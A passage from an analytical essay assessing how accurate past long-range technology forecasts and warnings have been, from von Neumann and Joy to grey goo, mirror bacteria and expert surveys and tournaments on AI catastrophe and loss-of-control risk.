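The team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. One forecaster in the sample predicted in 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level reached 380 about five years late, which still counts as a success because 30% of 28 years is more than eight years.

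About 35% of the forecasts passed.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without figures | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

(The other 15 forecasts used two methods with too few cases to compare.) Forecasts about population did best, at 41%, and those about the economy did worst, at 18%. Forecasts about technology scored 37%.

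Trend lines did better than experts in this table, perhaps because some subjects are easier to forecast than others. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964, whose panel had to guess about subjects as different as vaccines and robots. All 37 forecasts in the second row came from a single NASA report, in which engineers predicted the progress of spacecraft that they were helping to build.

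Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better than that. This can't be right for expert opinion, which scored below 21%. Her statistical test found that expert opinion wasn't clearly worse than guessing, but it couldn't show that any method was better.

Mullins also concluded that forecasts of more than 20 years did as well as forecasts of ten years, which seems to contradict the usual view that errors grow the further ahead a forecast looks. However, the grading rule allows long forecasts a much wider margin of error. A ten-year forecast has to fall within a seven-year window, while a 30-year forecast has a 19-year window. The last column below shows how often a random guess would succeed at each length, calculated using her method.

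| Years ahead | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

Ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses, but the longest-range forecasts did little better than guesses. So the study gives no reason to think that people can forecast 30 years ahead as accurately as ten.

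### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he points out that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. In 1978 forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. Mullins's team counted this as a failure because the share had already passed 55% in 1985, slightly too early for the 30% rule. The RAND panel predicted in 1964 that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins's team decided that the bazooka fit this description and recorded an error of 42 years, because the US Army had introduced it in 1942.

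Muehlhauser had hoped to find out whether long-range forecasting works at all. He concluded that past exercises could teach him little, for several reasons:

- **Vague wording.** The RAND panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is.
- **Missing facts.** A forecaster in 1980 expected 400 cities to have passed a million people by 2000. This sounds easy to check, but sources disagree about where a city ends, and those that Mullins's team found had no figure for 2000 itself.
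- **No stated probabilities.** Most forecasters gave no number, so nobody can check their calibration.
- **No baseline.** Anyone can get a high score by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. To know whether forecasters showed skill, one needs to know how well a simple method would have done on the same questions.

He adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, because hardly anybody planned to check their work. Researchers also rarely designed studies that could show why one forecaster beat another. Finally, even a good study may be of little use for judging forecasts on a different kind of question. A good record of forecasting population growth is only weak evidence that someone can predict whether people will lose control of AI.

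These problems affect warnings more than most forecasts. People who warn of disaster often avoid dates and numbers, sometimes for the good reason that they don't know them. Such warnings therefore lack a good track record partly because there are few records to judge them by.

### Futurists and insiders

Well-known futurists often claim much better results. Kurzweil, the inventor whose book alarmed Joy, reviewed 147 of his own predictions and judged 86% of them correct or nearly so, but he chose how to interpret each one. The total number of predictions also matters, because someone who gets 20 right out of 500 has been wrong 96% of the time and can still publish an impressive list of successes.

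Kurzweil forecasts by finding exponential growth and extending it. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would add more than a year every year within a decade, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. He started from too high a rate and then assumed that it would accelerate. Life expectancy in the United States was rising by about 0.2 years per year, and it rose by only about two years over the decade.

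He did far better on computers. In 1990 he expected a machine to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Many experts thought that date was far too early. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in such a test picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Albright found the same difference between computing and everything else in Kahn and Wiener's list.

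Other futurists made the same mistake with trends that were about to end. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. In 1981, the physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010. Both could cite years of rapid progress, but neither explained convincingly who would pay for the next stage.

People who know one industry in detail have sometimes made better forecasts. In 1995 Bill Gates told Microsoft's managers in a memo that web browsers might make the underlying operating system unimportant, which would threaten the company's main business. Much of that happened. Gates knew how the software worked and what his competitors were trying to do, and he was forecasting the future of one product rather than of civilisation. But this kind of knowledge isn't enough. In 2007 his successor, Steve Ballmer, had just as much information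 and said there was no chance that the iPhone would gain significant market share.

Scepticism can also produce a good forecasting record. The economist Bryan Caplan won his first 23 public bets, mostly by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and betting against it. In January 2023 he bet that no AI would earn top marks on his economics exams before 2029. Within three months GPT-4 got an A on one. Betting against dramatic change usually works, but past wins are little help in predicting the rare changes that do come, which are the ones that matter for a warning.

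All these cases are hand-picked, so they show ways of going wrong but not how common each one is. They fit the overall impression given in *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal forum post, that futurists have been fairly good at judging what will be technically possible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting social effects or which products people will buy. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of airships. Inventors were right that they would fly, but writers expected them to capture cities and sink navies.

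### Von Neumann and Joy, claim by claim

Von Neumann's essay and Joy's article can be graded because both contain claims with dates. Ellenberg (2025) explains in *Americans to Celebrate* that von Neumann looked ahead to 1980 because *Fortune* had asked a group of prominent Americans for their views of the next 25 years. The table also includes one claim by Brown and Duguid, because critics make forecasts too.

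| Claim | Date | Outcome by October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power becomes far cheaper, and energy may be free | "A few decades" after 1955 | Wrong | Von Neumann |
| Automation advances quickly | By about 1980 | Right, but vague | Von Neumann |
| People deliberately control the climate | A few decades after 1955 | Wrong | Von Neumann |
| Weapons make the world dangerously small | 1980 | Right about the weapons; no nuclear war | Von Neumann |
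| Molecular electronics becomes enormously lucrative | 2010 | Wrong | Joy |
| A breakthrough makes molecular assemblers possible | 2020 | Wrong | Joy |
| Computers a million times as powerful as a PC of 2000 | 2030 | Not due; close for AI calculations, far off for ordinary programs | Joy |
| Computing power makes an intelligent robot possible | 2030 | Not due | Joy |
| Language processing stays forever around the corner | None given | Wrong after about 20 years | Brown and Duguid |

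Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News still quote von Neumann's line that "energy may be free—just like the unmetered air". The word "may" makes the sentence hard to call false. But he was much firmer about reactors, which he thought would undoubtedly improve a great deal after a decade of serious industrial effort. Instead, they became more expensive in the United States. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate.

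He was right about the physics of the climate but wrong about people's intentions. Nobody has deliberately taken control of the world's climate, though the American military did seed clouds over Vietnam between 1967 and 1972 to make supply routes muddy. In 1977 governments agreed a treaty against hostile changes to the environment. The warming from coal and oil, which he mentioned only as a sign of what was possible, became the main problem.

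Von Neumann's most important claim was that, given the explosives people would have by 1980, "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable". The world had roughly 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1955 and more than 50,000 in 1980. In June 1980 a faulty chip made American warning computers report a Soviet missile attack that wasn't happening. The danger was real, but von Neumann declined to say whether it would lead to war, calling any firm answer presumptuous. That was honest, but it meant no outcome could have proved him wrong.

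Joy's least accurate forecasts were about nanotechnology. He used "molecular electronics" to mean circuits in which single molecules act as components. The field looked promising for about two years after his article. In 2002 an investigation found that Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs, who had reported some of its most exciting results, had invented data. Researchers have built single-molecule devices since then, but no large industry has followed. Many phone screens use organic molecules, but in films containing vast numbers of them, so they don't meet Joy's definition.

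Joy's forecast of a millionfold gain in computing power in 30 years may turn out to be right, but for the wrong reason. Until 1999 he had expected chips to reach physical limits in about 2010, but he then came to think molecular electronics would take over. A millionfold gain in 30 years means doubling every 18 months, since twenty doublings multiply a number by about a million. A fast PC in 2000 could do a few billion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does several hundred thousand times as many, about a million billion, of the low-precision calculations that AI systems use, and newer chips do more. But these chips cost as much as a car, and most of their advantage comes from doing many simple calculations at once. A program that must run its steps in order is only tens of times faster than it was in 2000.

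Joy wrote that computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, which is a weaker claim than predicting that someone would build one. AI systems can already do much of the talking and reasoning he had in mind. Robots still have trouble with ordinary physical jobs such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, and none can build a copy of itself from raw materials, a last step that he thought would be small.

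The critics' record is also mixed. Brown and Duguid were right that artificial replicators would be fragile and hard to build, but wrong to list natural language processing, computers' handling of ordinary human language, among the technologies that are always about to arrive. Later events also weakened their example of genetically modified crops. European resistance lasted, but farmers worldwide now plant more than 200 million hectares of these crops, over four times the area in 2000.

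Joy's mistakes weaken some parts of his argument more than others. Nothing he expected from nanotechnology, one of the three technologies he listed, has arrived on time. He gave no date for an engineered plague, so the record can't count for or against him there. In computing, he was less wrong than the people who corrected him. Von Neumann had already warned that technological changes transform political and social life, and that people's first guesses about the effects are mostly wrong.

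### Grey goo

Joy's fear of runaway nanomachines, or grey goo, came from the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. Joy quotes his warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread on the wind, outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

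Assemblers would have to copy themselves to be useful, and their rapid multiplication would also make them dangerous. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley explained in *Scientific American* in 2001 why self-replication was essential. An assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms in about 30 grams of a typical material. But if the assembler itself consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself in a second, there would be 2⁶⁰ assemblers, about a billion billion, after 60 seconds. Together they could make the 30 grams in less than a thousandth of a second.

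Smalley thought that no such machine could exist. He argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that they wouldn't fit because they would be made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which follows instructions to assemble proteins. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that he had never proposed to rely on enzymes and accused Smalley of attacking a design that wasn't Drexler's.

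Neither Drexler nor Smalley won their debate outright. Molecular machines can copy themselves, as they do in cells, so Smalley couldn't rule out every kind of replicator. But Drexler had to show that a dry, general-purpose assembler would work, and more than twenty years later nobody has built one.

By 2004 Drexler had changed his mind about the risk of an accident. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturers would have no reason to make free-living replicators. A factory the size of a desktop printer could make products from supplied chemicals, they wrote, and its parts could no more escape and survive on their own than car parts could. Drexler still warned that somebody might build a dangerous replicator deliberately, but he said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

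In 2000 the researcher Robert Freitas calculated how much heat replicators would give off while consuming living things. If they worked slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures, they would need around 20 months to finish. If they finished in days, they would produce so much heat that people would almost certainly notice. This weakens the idea that replicators would destroy life before anyone understood what was happening, though it doesn't make them harmless.

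Alarm about runaway nanomachines contributed to violence in 2011, when a group in Mexico that cited the danger sent a parcel bomb that injured two professors at a technical university near Mexico City. Nobody, including the professors, could make such machines.

### Rees's bet

In 2002 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, offered a bet on the website Long Bets. He predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks people exaggerate such dangers, later took the other side.

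Whether Rees's prediction came true depends on how Covid-19 began, even though its wording seems precise, with a number, a deadline and a definition of the cause. Covid-19 had killed at least 1.8 million people by the deadline. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but wrong if people caught it from animals without any laboratory being involved.

The deaths are easy to count, but the bet also depends on what caused the pandemic, which investigators haven't established and may never establish. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information it needed. That January, the CIA had judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence.

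The bet is also only a partial test of Rees's views. In a book published in 2003, he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of getting through the century without a serious setback. If he lost the bet, that would be only weak evidence about the next 80 years. A win would not have shown that he understood the risk either, since an even bet is quite easy to win by luck.

### Mirror bacteria

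In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about a hypothetical organism, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms, which chemists can make.

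Immune systems detect bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so many defences might not respond to mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect mirror ones. A mirror bacterium could therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away and proposed that nobody try.

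The scientists argued that a mirror bacterium would not necessarily starve, although most food has the wrong handedness for it. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, are the same in both forms, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the means to digest normal sugars. It is less certain whether it would grow fast enough outside a laboratory to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can test this directly without making a mirror bacterium.

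The response has been quick by the standards of earlier warnings. Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror life. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to stop. Mirror proteins break down slowly in the body, which makes them attractive as drugs, and some chemists object to restrictions on tools such as a mirror ribosome, which would make the drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

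This warning avoids several weaknesses of the grey goo alarm. Its authors included people with the skills to build the organism. They published about 300 pages of technical argument that others could criticize, and they asked for a narrow limit while the work still had little commercial value. Following their advice would therefore mean giving up much less than Joy's call to abandon whole fields, though none of this shows that the danger is as great as they fear.

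### How common false alarms are

If most warnings about technology turned out to be false, that would be a reason to discount new ones. In a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless precautions. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that didn't exist. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists still disagreed about it, or no regulator had acted.

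The four cases were food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, a disease of maize and the swine flu of 1976. That year a new flu strain killed a soldier at an American army base, and the government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never occurred. Several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 alleged ones, which shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since checking rules out most of the examples. This doesn't mean that 5% of all warnings are false, because they started with alleged mistakes instead of a complete list of warnings. They also required that regulators had acted, so an alarm that everybody ignored couldn't count as false even if it was wrong. Nor did they count cases in which scientists still disagreed, though some of those may prove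 false in the end.

Most of their cases also differ from the warning about control because they concern a product or a disease that already existed. Scientists could measure doses, compare exposed people with others and change their minds as the evidence came in. For example, saccharin caused tumours in rats, but later research showed that the mechanism didn't apply to people, and the United States dropped its warning label in 2000. Scientists can't run such studies on a machine that nobody has built. Regulators can also reverse a mistaken ban on a sweetener.

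Better comparisons come from scientists who worried about something new and irreversible. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation reduced the estimated chance to three in a million, and Teller later dismissed the possibility altogether. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined the DNA of different species, for fear of creating new diseases. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on precautions and relaxed them as reassuring evidence came in.

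In both cases the people closest to the work raised the alarm and then found a way to check it. The physicists calculated how fast a fireball loses heat, and the biologists tested whether weakened laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab. Both alarms look excessive now, but it was reasonable to go ahead because of those checks. Two cases are too few for a base rate, and there's no equivalent calculation yet for how a capable AI system will behave over many years.

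### What survivors can't observe

Like the record of past inventions, the record of past warnings cannot include a case that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

Suppose one theory puts the yearly risk of extinction since 1946 at 0.01%, and another puts it at 2%. The chance of surviving 80 years is about 99% on the low-risk theory and 20% on the high-risk one. Someone who first thought the theories equally likely would ordinarily raise the probability of the low-risk theory from 50% to 83% after seeing humanity survive. But anyone able to do this calculation must have survived. If survival was the only outcome they could have observed, it may not be evidence for either theory, in which case they should stay at 50%. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called a related effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, arguing that the geological record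 will make the worst disasters look rarer than they are.

Some argue that humanity's survival is evidence that the risk was low, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. The argument uses an example from the philosopher John Leslie, whom Joy cites for an estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, who all fire and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

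The firing squad argument seems right, because the prisoner could easily have died and the theory that the marksmen meant to miss explains why they didn't. By the same reasoning, a long record of human survival is evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and if that risk had been 1 in 87,000 every year, they would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long. But this record is informative about asteroids and volcanoes because they were a threat the whole time. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years and capable AI systems for only a few, so survival so far is little evidence of how dangerous they are, whether or not the argument is right.

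The selection problem is also smaller for the warning about losing control than for warnings of extinction. People could permanently lose control of a technology and survive to write about it, so the fact that this has never happened to humanity as a whole counts as evidence.

Smaller failures also leave people alive to record them, and some have already happened in biology. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to spread around the world. It was almost identical to samples from the 1950s, whereas a virus that had kept circulating naturally would have mutated, so most researchers suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It may have killed about 700,000 people. Nobody could contain the virus once it had spread, though the pandemic was mild because many older people were already immune.

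Counts of such accidents are useful for technologies that fail often, in both small and large ways, because the small failures may give some idea of how likely a large one is. They are much less useful for something like a mirror bacterium, whose first escape could also be the worst.

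## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Where there are no accidents to count, researchers can still ask people who know a technology what they expect to happen. They have turned those opinions into numbers in four main ways:

- **Open canvass.** Organisers invite a large number of people, who may pass the invitation on, and publish the answers of whoever replies. People usually pick one of two or three options and explain their choice. The result is a share of respondents, not a probability.
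- **One-off survey.** Researchers choose people by a fixed rule, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and ask each for a probability or a date. They usually report the median, the answer in the middle.
- **Delphi.** Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then answer again, often over three rounds. The anonymity should keep them from deferring to a famous colleague.
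- **Tournament.** Forecasters give probabilities on many questions, argue about them, and can win money for accuracy as some of the questions resolve.

In the 1950s, the think tank RAND developed Delphi, a method in which experts exchange views over several rounds. The method has a poor early record. The 1964 RAND study that did so badly in Mullins's count used it. One study isn't enough to condemn a method, but this one shows that experts can still be wrong after several rounds.

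### What internet specialists expected of 2020

The poll closest to the subject is Anderson and Rainie's *The Future of the Internet II* (2006), a project of the Pew Research Center and Elon University that asked 742 internet specialists about seven scenarios for 2020. In one scenario, intelligent agents would cut "direct human input so completely out of some key activities", such as surveillance and security, that "technology beyond our control will generate dangers and dependencies". People would not recognise these "until it is impossible to reverse them". The scenario ended with a "J-curve" of ever faster change.

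Of the 742 respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% didn't answer. To recruit them, Anderson and Rainie started with people who had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, added members of bodies such as the Internet Society, and encouraged them to invite colleagues. They warned that the sample was not random and that nobody could calculate its margin of error.

The 42% is the share of people who agreed, not the probability of the scenario. Someone who thought the scenario barely more likely than not would tick the same box as someone who was certain. If all 742 people had thought it 45% likely, the share agreeing could have been zero.

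The written reasons are more useful, and Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006) collects dozens of them. Engineers and computer scientists tended to disagree with the scenario, and many objected to the phrase "impossible to reverse". Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, wrote that until a computer can stop people unplugging it, "it will never be completely out of control". Pekka Nikander of Ericsson argued that people could reverse any technical change as long as they still controlled the police and other armed forces, though perhaps only through a social and economic collapse. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the scenario "the AI bogeyman", which he said is "always around 20 years away, whatever the year".

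Many of those who took the scenario seriously were sociologists, officials and people who worked on network policy. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union thought people were building networks faster than they were learning how one failure could set off others. The technology writer Howard Rheingold pointed to power grids that were already too complex to control predictably at all times. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, argued that people always have control but often give it up. Her example was the airline agent who says the computer won't allow something, even though a person chose to program it that way.

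By 2020 parts of the scenario had come true. Software carried out most trading on American stock exchanges and had created new dangers. Henry Potts of University College London had mentioned trading programs in his answer, and in May 2010 automated selling helped wipe out nearly $1 trillion of share value within minutes, though prices largely recovered the same day. Alejandro Pisanty of the Internet Society had joked that engineers should put hydraulic steering back into aircraft. In 2018 and 2019 faulty sensor readings caused an automatic system to push down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and 346 people died. Switches in the cockpit could cut off the system, but neither crew regained control in time.

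In both cases people found out what had gone wrong and changed it. Exchanges tightened their automatic trading halts, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had modified it. Nobody has identified a danger in surveillance, security or tracking that had become impossible to reverse by 2020, so the 54% were right about the scenario as written. The wording also covers dangers that people recognise only when it is too late, so one could have existed in 2020 without anyone seeing it, but none has come to light in the six years since.

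But many of the sceptics' reasons were overstated. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that heavy automation had not led to dangers and dependencies in the past, and the airliners are a clear counterexample. Sean Mead, an internet consultant, may have made the best forecast. He expected autonomous technology to cause damage that would lead people to install safeguards, much as germs provoke an immune response. This describes the trading halts well, but it depends on the first damage being small enough to learn from.

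### The canvass about 2035

In the summer of 2022 the same two institutions asked a related question, and this time most respondents were pessimistic. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, 56% thought that smart machines in 2035 would not be "designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most decisions people make with technology, while 44% thought they would be.

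The questions are too different for the change from 42% to 56% to show a rise in worry. A pessimist in 2006 had to believe in irreversible dangers within 15 years, while one in 2022 only had to think that companies would make their settings hard to find. The 2022 organisers invited more than 10,000 people and got 540 answers, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In its account of the method, Pew Research Center also describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that humans will be in control, although hoping for something is different from expecting it.

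Several people answered both times, and some changed their minds. In 2006 the privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg feared "architectures of surveillance over which we will lose control". In 2022 he expected new laws to shut down systems that did not meet high standards of human oversight. Pisanty, who had joked about hydraulic steering, became more worried, and now thought that governments and companies would leave citizens very little influence.

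In 2006 the forecaster Paul Saffo feared that intelligent machines would one day treat people as pets. He was still pessimistic in his essay for the later canvass, published by Pew Research Center, but for a different reason. He argued that machines would always work for somebody, and that their managers would leave everyone else "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity". J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University likewise thought people would be asking which humans were in control. Some of the 56% were therefore predicting control by a few people, which is closer to rule by the elite Kaczynski described than to an AI takeover.

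### Asking about many risks at once

Participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks estimated the probabilities of disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median estimates.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
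| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. The participants thought extinction ten times as likely from nanotechnology weapons as from a nanotechnology accident, so they feared misuse much more than runaway machines. They also seem to have regarded AI differently from other risks. They thought AI as likely to kill everyone as to kill a billion people, but a natural pandemic a hundred times less likely to kill everyone than to kill a billion. Apparently they thought an AI hostile enough to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

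Sandberg and Bostrom advised caution about the results. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they did not report how many people took part. People who attend a conference on catastrophes also probably worry about them more than most people do. The ranking looks dated too. Nanotechnology weapons shared first place with AI, but nobody has built the machines such weapons would need, and the participants may partly have been ranking what people at such conferences discussed in 2008.

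They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency for people's estimates of the parts of a category to add up to more than their estimate of the whole. In an experiment from 1994, one group of Stanford students estimated that 58% of deaths had natural causes. Another group estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

The same bias may affect a much larger Delphi study from late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When they imagined that governments and companies had taken practical steps to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks,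 environmental harm and the concentration of power, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Those numbers are surprisingly large when combined. If the 24 risks were independent, 18 of them at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the experts were not committed to that figure, but few of them would probably have given an answer close to it if asked directly.

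Their definition of catastrophe also included disasters far smaller than the end of civilisation, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost the United States. An expert could expect several such events and still think people would stay in control throughout.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the group wrote to people who had published at six leading venues, and about 15% of them (2,778) replied. The group asked some of them how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It asked others how likely this was within a set period, or as a result of people's inability to control advanced AI systems.

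| Version of the question (2023) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The first and last rows can't both be right. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome (deliberate misuse is another), so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Psychologists know this mistake well. People often find an event more believable when they hear a reason for it. The effect here is smaller than the difference in medians. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the means differ by only about three percentage points.

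The wording of the question also affects how many respondents seem worried. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the paper's finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk above 10%, depending on the version of the question. When AI Impacts asked how good or bad advanced AI would be, 38% gave extremely bad effects at least a 10% chance.

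AI Impacts collected its fourth set of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean rose by only about two points, so the doubled median probably reflects a modest shift among people in the middle rather than sudden, widespread alarm.

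The dates moved more steadily. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 56-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and formed one based on how the question was worded.

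Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question. The objection is partly fair, because "severe disempowerment" covers a world in which people survive in comfort but decide nothing, and headlines about the survey usually mention only extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated the method because of misunderstandings, which arose partly because her group had described it too briefly.

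A harder problem is that most of the people invited didn't reply. In the latest round AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. About 760 respondents gave a risk of at least 10%, which is less than 4% of the people invited. If those who didn't reply think like those who did, about half of the field shares this view, but the survey alone can't show whether they do. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from.

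Respondents who see a real chance of catastrophe don't necessarily worry about it most. In the same survey, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, while fewer than half expressed that much concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

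### The tournament

The most elaborate attempt to improve on such surveys was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had records of high accuracy on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and related subjects.

They worked in four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone and wrote down reasons.
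2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers formed mixed teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the arguments of another team, and everyone gave a final forecast.

The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For longer-range questions, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. Participants could also earn money by writing arguments that helped others forecast better.

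A catastrophe here meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. These are the final medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
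| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every risk. They put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high, and from an engineered pathogen a hundred times as high. Both groups thought nuclear weapons seriously threatened hundreds of millions of people but were very unlikely to kill everybody. Neither group was estimating loss of control itself, so a world in which machines made all the decisions but kept eight billion people alive would not have counted as a catastrophe.

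Months of paid argument hardly reduced the difference, which is odd because sensible people who share all their evidence should normally move closer together. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether bad incentives were to blame, since nobody can collect a prize for having predicted extinction. Rewarding people for guessing one another's answers avoids that problem but may also encourage them to stay close to their own group's view.

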